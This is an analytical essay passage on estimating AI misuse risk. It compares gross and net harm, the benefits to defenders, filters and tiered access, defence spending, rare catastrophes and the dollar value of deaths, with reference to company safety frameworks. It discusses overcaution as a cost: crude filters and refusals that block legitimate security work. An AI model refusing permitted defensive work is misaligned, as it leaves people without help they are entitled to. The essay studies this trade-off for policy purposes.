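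The gross figure isn't enough to decide which safeguard to use. A cruder filter might stop as much of the attackers' harm but also block defensive work worth $30 million, and losses would then be higher than with no filter.

| Version of the model | Harm added | Harm prevented | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | $30m | $50m | −$20m |
| Precise filter | $5m | $48m | −$43m |
| Crude filter | $5m | $20m | −$15m |

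OpenAI faced this problem with Astra, the first model it rated as having critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also warned that its safety checks could slow or stop legitimate security work, and that it expected more of this at launch than it ultimately wants. It didn't estimate how much defensive work the checks would block, so outsiders can't tell whether the checks are closer to the precise filter or the crude one.

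### Whether to release

Releasing a model helps both attackers and defenders, so the net figure is the one to use for judging whether a release lowers total harm. A regulator who used only the gross figure could block a model that would lower total harm.

Much of this conflict disappears if the company adds safeguards before anyone judges the release. With the precise filter, the model adds only $5 million of harm, which a regulator might accept without counting any benefit. The conflict remains when safeguards can't prevent much of the harm, as with an open-weight model whose users can remove the safeguards.

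Companies' published rules mostly deal with something closer to gross risk than net risk. They use *residual risk* to mean the risk that remains after the developer's own safeguards, not after hospitals and banks have improved their defences.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before the company deploys a model with high-risk abilities. An internal advisory group judges this from the model's abilities, the threats they create, the safeguards, and the risk from other developers' models, but the list doesn't include benefits to defenders. The framework also requires OpenAI to contribute to better cyberdefence tools when a model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity, but this doesn't offset the model's risk.

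OpenAI also publishes a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which summarises how it follows the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and covers California's law on frontier AI. Under this framework, OpenAI decides whether to accept a risk by considering the scale and probability of the remaining harm, the safeguards and a safety margin. If the remaining risk is too high, it doesn't deploy the model without further safeguards. This test doesn't mention benefits either.

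Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still lets Google accept weaker protection of a model's weights if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". But to release a model with dangerous misuse abilities outside the company, Google must separately find that the remaining risk of harm is acceptable. The factors include how well the safeguards work, what similar public models can do, and how often related harm has occurred. A more general sentence about "balancing safety with innovation" may also let Google consider benefits, but it doesn't explain how.

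Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has staff record the "intended uses and anticipated benefits of the model" during planning, partly to identify similar models for comparison. When the company later decides whether to deploy the model, the framework directs decision-makers to the assessment of residual risk.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to analyse the risk that remains from each threat in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months, and then explain whether "the identified risks are justified by corresponding benefits" and why. If Anthropic thinks the industry-wide risk from AI is high but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to it, it must also analyse the benefits of keeping its models or building more advanced ones. If this argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

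The benefits in that analysis include Anthropic's mission and its ability to contribute to safety research and policy. These benefits may be real, but they are not defensive credit, because a company could use them to justify a release without expecting it to prevent any break-ins.

The industry has agreed that benefits to defenders matter, but not on how to count them. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Microsoft and the four companies above. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) tells firms to "weigh and consider defender benefits that their models provide" when they judge cyber risk. It offers no formula, and lists trade-offs between risk and benefit as continuing work that needs input from policymakers and others outside the companies.

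A rule can also account for defence in how it defines a dangerous ability. The Forum's January 2026 list of thresholds includes one from Meta for AI that finds and exploits critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software "before defenders can find and patch them". Under that wording, a model could be above the threshold one year and below it the next if defenders became faster.

A release test that leaves out benefits has the practical advantage of not relying on the company's estimate of prevented harm. The company profits from a high estimate, and outsiders can rarely check it. If a model adds $30 million of harm and prevents $20 million, but the company claims it prevents $50 million, the model would pass a net test even though releasing it raises losses by $10 million. A regulator could count only the benefits for which the company has good evidence. That would sometimes block a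 useful model, but less often than counting no benefits.

### Whom to give access

A single total, gross or net, is too coarse for decisions about access. The company needs both figures for each group of users. Suppose the model without a filter has these effects:

| Users | Harm they add | Harm they prevent | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved security teams | $1m | $30m | −$29m |
| Other identified businesses | $4m | $15m | −$11m |
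| Anonymous accounts | $25m | $5m | +$20m |
| Everyone | $30m | $50m | −$20m |

Opening the model to everyone lowers losses by $20 million, but excluding anonymous accounts would lower them by $40 million. The favourable total doesn't show that anonymous accounts do more harm than good. A company that used only the gross column and barred any group adding more than $2 million of harm would also exclude ordinary businesses and lose a net benefit of $11 million.

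These figures would change once the company started checking identities. If attackers responded by registering fake businesses, $10 million of the harm might move from the last group to the second, which would then add $14 million of harm and prevent $15 million. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people can fabricate credentials, change employers or misuse access from inside a legitimate organisation. It also notes that small organisations may lack the resources to pass strict checks, so part of the $15 million in prevented harm could also be lost.

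A company can give different users different levels of access. After the first testers, OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced security work to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Other users would get the model with tighter limits, and accounts that seemed risky would get more refusals. In the example, the company could apply the crude filter to anonymous users but not to approved teams. Honest anonymous users would lose some protection, but less than if the company excluded them.

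### Where to spend on defence

Someone with a fixed budget for defence needs to know how much harm still occurs and how much of it each extra dollar would prevent. Neither gross nor net risk gives this directly, because both measure changes from a baseline.

Suppose fraud cost $100 million a year and break-ins cost $120 million before the model existed. With the precise filter, the model adds $2 million of fraud and prevents $8 million, so fraud now costs $94 million. It adds $3 million of break-ins and prevents $40 million, so break-ins now cost $83 million. A government that looked only at the net changes would see both problems shrinking and might spend nothing. One that looked only at gross risk would spend its money on break-ins, because the model adds slightly more harm there, even though fraud now costs more.

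But if $1 million spent on checking payments would prevent 5% of the remaining fraud, it would save $4.7 million. If the same money would prevent 3% of the remaining break-ins, it would save about $2.5 million. The government should pay for the payment checks, even though the model adds less fraud than break-ins and has already reduced fraud on net.

A detailed gross estimate can still help defenders find weak points. Murray and colleagues estimate that AI helps attackers most with three of the 14 tactics in the standard catalogue: getting into a network, running malicious code there, and disrupting or destroying systems. The estimates varied a lot within each tactic, so this ranking is only a rough guide. Blocking the tactic where AI helps attackers most isn't necessarily the best defence, because blocking one that AI hardly affects may cost less and stop just as many attacks.

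### When an average misleads

All these examples treat harm as a yearly average in dollars. That works reasonably well for fraud, which happens often enough for the average to resemble a normal year. But a rare disaster can account for most of the expected harm without appearing in any year's statistics.

Suppose a model prevents $50 million of ordinary crime every year but adds a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The disaster risk adds $100 million a year to expected harm, for a net increase of $50 million. Yet there is a 99.9% chance that ten years will pass without the disaster, and loss statistics would then show only the savings.

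The result also depends on a probability that nobody can measure accurately. If the yearly chance is 1 in 30,000, the disaster adds about $33 million and the net change is −$17 million. At 1 in 20,000 the net change is zero, and at higher probabilities it is positive. Years of data on fraud and break-ins would make the $50 million figure more precise but would not help distinguish between these probabilities.

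Expert estimates are weakest on the numbers that determine how bad the worst outcomes could be. Murray and colleagues found that human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack, than about probabilities. Damage has no upper limit, unlike a probability. The experts also disagreed more about AI's effect when the AI could solve harder benchmark tasks. The simulated experts were less uncertain than the humans, especially about more capable AI, so the scenarios that relied on them may give too little weight to extreme losses.

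Even if the probability is right, many small savings may not make up for one disaster. Insurers, banks and repair teams can deal with thousands of ordinary break-ins spread over a year, but an attack that disables all these institutions at once also destroys the means of recovery. An estimator should include the further losses this causes in the $1 trillion. The estimator might also give catastrophic losses extra weight because they are harder to reverse. If each dollar lost in the disaster counted three times, the result for the version with a 1 in 30,000 chance would change from −$17 million to +$50 million. That weight is a value judgement, so the estimator should state it separately from the forecast.

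The companies' frameworks avoid some of this problem by covering only severe outcomes. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Under that definition, preventing invoice fraud doesn't offset the risk of an attack on a national power grid. Repairing the grid's control software could offset that risk, because it makes the same kind of disaster less likely. A framework for severe risks can therefore give credit for defences, but only for those that reduce severe risks.

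### Comparing money with deaths

An estimator who wants one total for cybercrime and epidemics needs a dollar value for each death. Suppose a model prevents $500 million of fraud a year but adds 40 expected deaths. At $10 million per death, the model lowers total harm by $100 million. At $20 million per death, it raises total harm by $300 million. The harm prevented and the harm added are equal at $12.5 million per death, and publishing that break-even value lets readers apply their own judgement.

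Existing thresholds are a poor source for this rate between deaths and dollars. One OpenAI framework counts risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, which would imply $20 million per death if the two were equally bad. On the same assumption, its other framework would imply $100 million per person if "thousands" meant 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" meant $200 billion. These thresholds determine which risks the company has to examine, and OpenAI doesn't present them as the value of a life.

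Some people would refuse to make the comparison, because money saved for one group can't make up for the death of someone else. The usual reply is that the regulator still has to either allow the model, accepting 40 expected deaths in return for $500 million, or block it, giving up the $500 million to avoid those deaths. Leaving the exchange rate unstated doesn't remove this trade-off, and it makes inconsistent decisions harder to notice. Suppose two models would each add 10 expected deaths, and the regulator allows the one that saves $100 million but blocks the one that saves $300 million. Reversing both decisions would save $200 million more with the same number of expected deaths.

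This reply is right that both choices involve losses, but a decision doesn't always show how much money the decision-maker thinks a life is worth. The regulator might have blocked the second model because its victims had no say, or because it distrusted the company's figures. Someone could also consistently reject every release that trades lives for money. That rule doesn't settle cases with lives on both sides, for example if a model adds 10 expected deaths from attacks but prevents 15 by keeping hospitals running. Comparing those deaths requires no exchange rate between lives and money, and refusing to subtract would mean ignoring that the model prevents five more deaths than it adds.

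### A report for all four decisions

The people making these decisions could use the same report if it kept the parts of the calculation separate. For the model with the precise filter, the main table might look like this, with invented 90% ranges in brackets:

| First year | Added without filter | Added with filter | Prevented with filter | Mainly protects | Harm still occurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
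| Fraud | $12m (4–40) | $2m (1–8) | $8m (1–20) | Bank customers | $94m |
| Break-ins | $18m (6–60) | $3m (1–12) | $40m (5–90) | Large firms | $83m |
| Deliberate epidemics | 40 deaths (0–900) | 4 deaths (0–100) | None yet | Nobody yet | 504 deaths |

A company deciding on safeguards would compare the first two columns of figures and check how much defensive work the filter blocks. To decide who gets access, it would also need the table of user groups. A regulator considering a release would take each row separately and subtract the prevented harm from the harm added with the filter in place. A government planning its spending would start from the last column and add the cost of reducing each kind of harm.

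Each row should also include the likelihood and size of the outcomes behind its average. The 40 deaths could come from a 1 in 50,000 chance of an epidemic that kills two million people, which is very different from 40 people dying every year. The report should repeat the table for later years, since defenders may need time to install fixes or finish testing a medicine. It should also identify which groups would suffer more harm and which would suffer less, because total harm can fall while one group's losses rise.

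Anthropic already keeps some of these parts separate. Its policy requires it to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' AI. Anthropic also plans to have outside experts publicly review its reports, but the policy requires this only in certain cases, such as when a report on a highly capable model leaves out important information. Reviewers could test a claim of prevented harm more easily if the policy also required Anthropic to estimate how much harm was prevented and who benefits.

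Murray and colleagues argue that publishing detailed estimates lets experts find where they disagree. In the table, two experts might agree that attackers add $3 million of break-ins, but one might put the prevented harm at $5 million and the other at $90 million. They would then know to look for data on how many companies install the fixes. They would not know this if they saw only a net figure.
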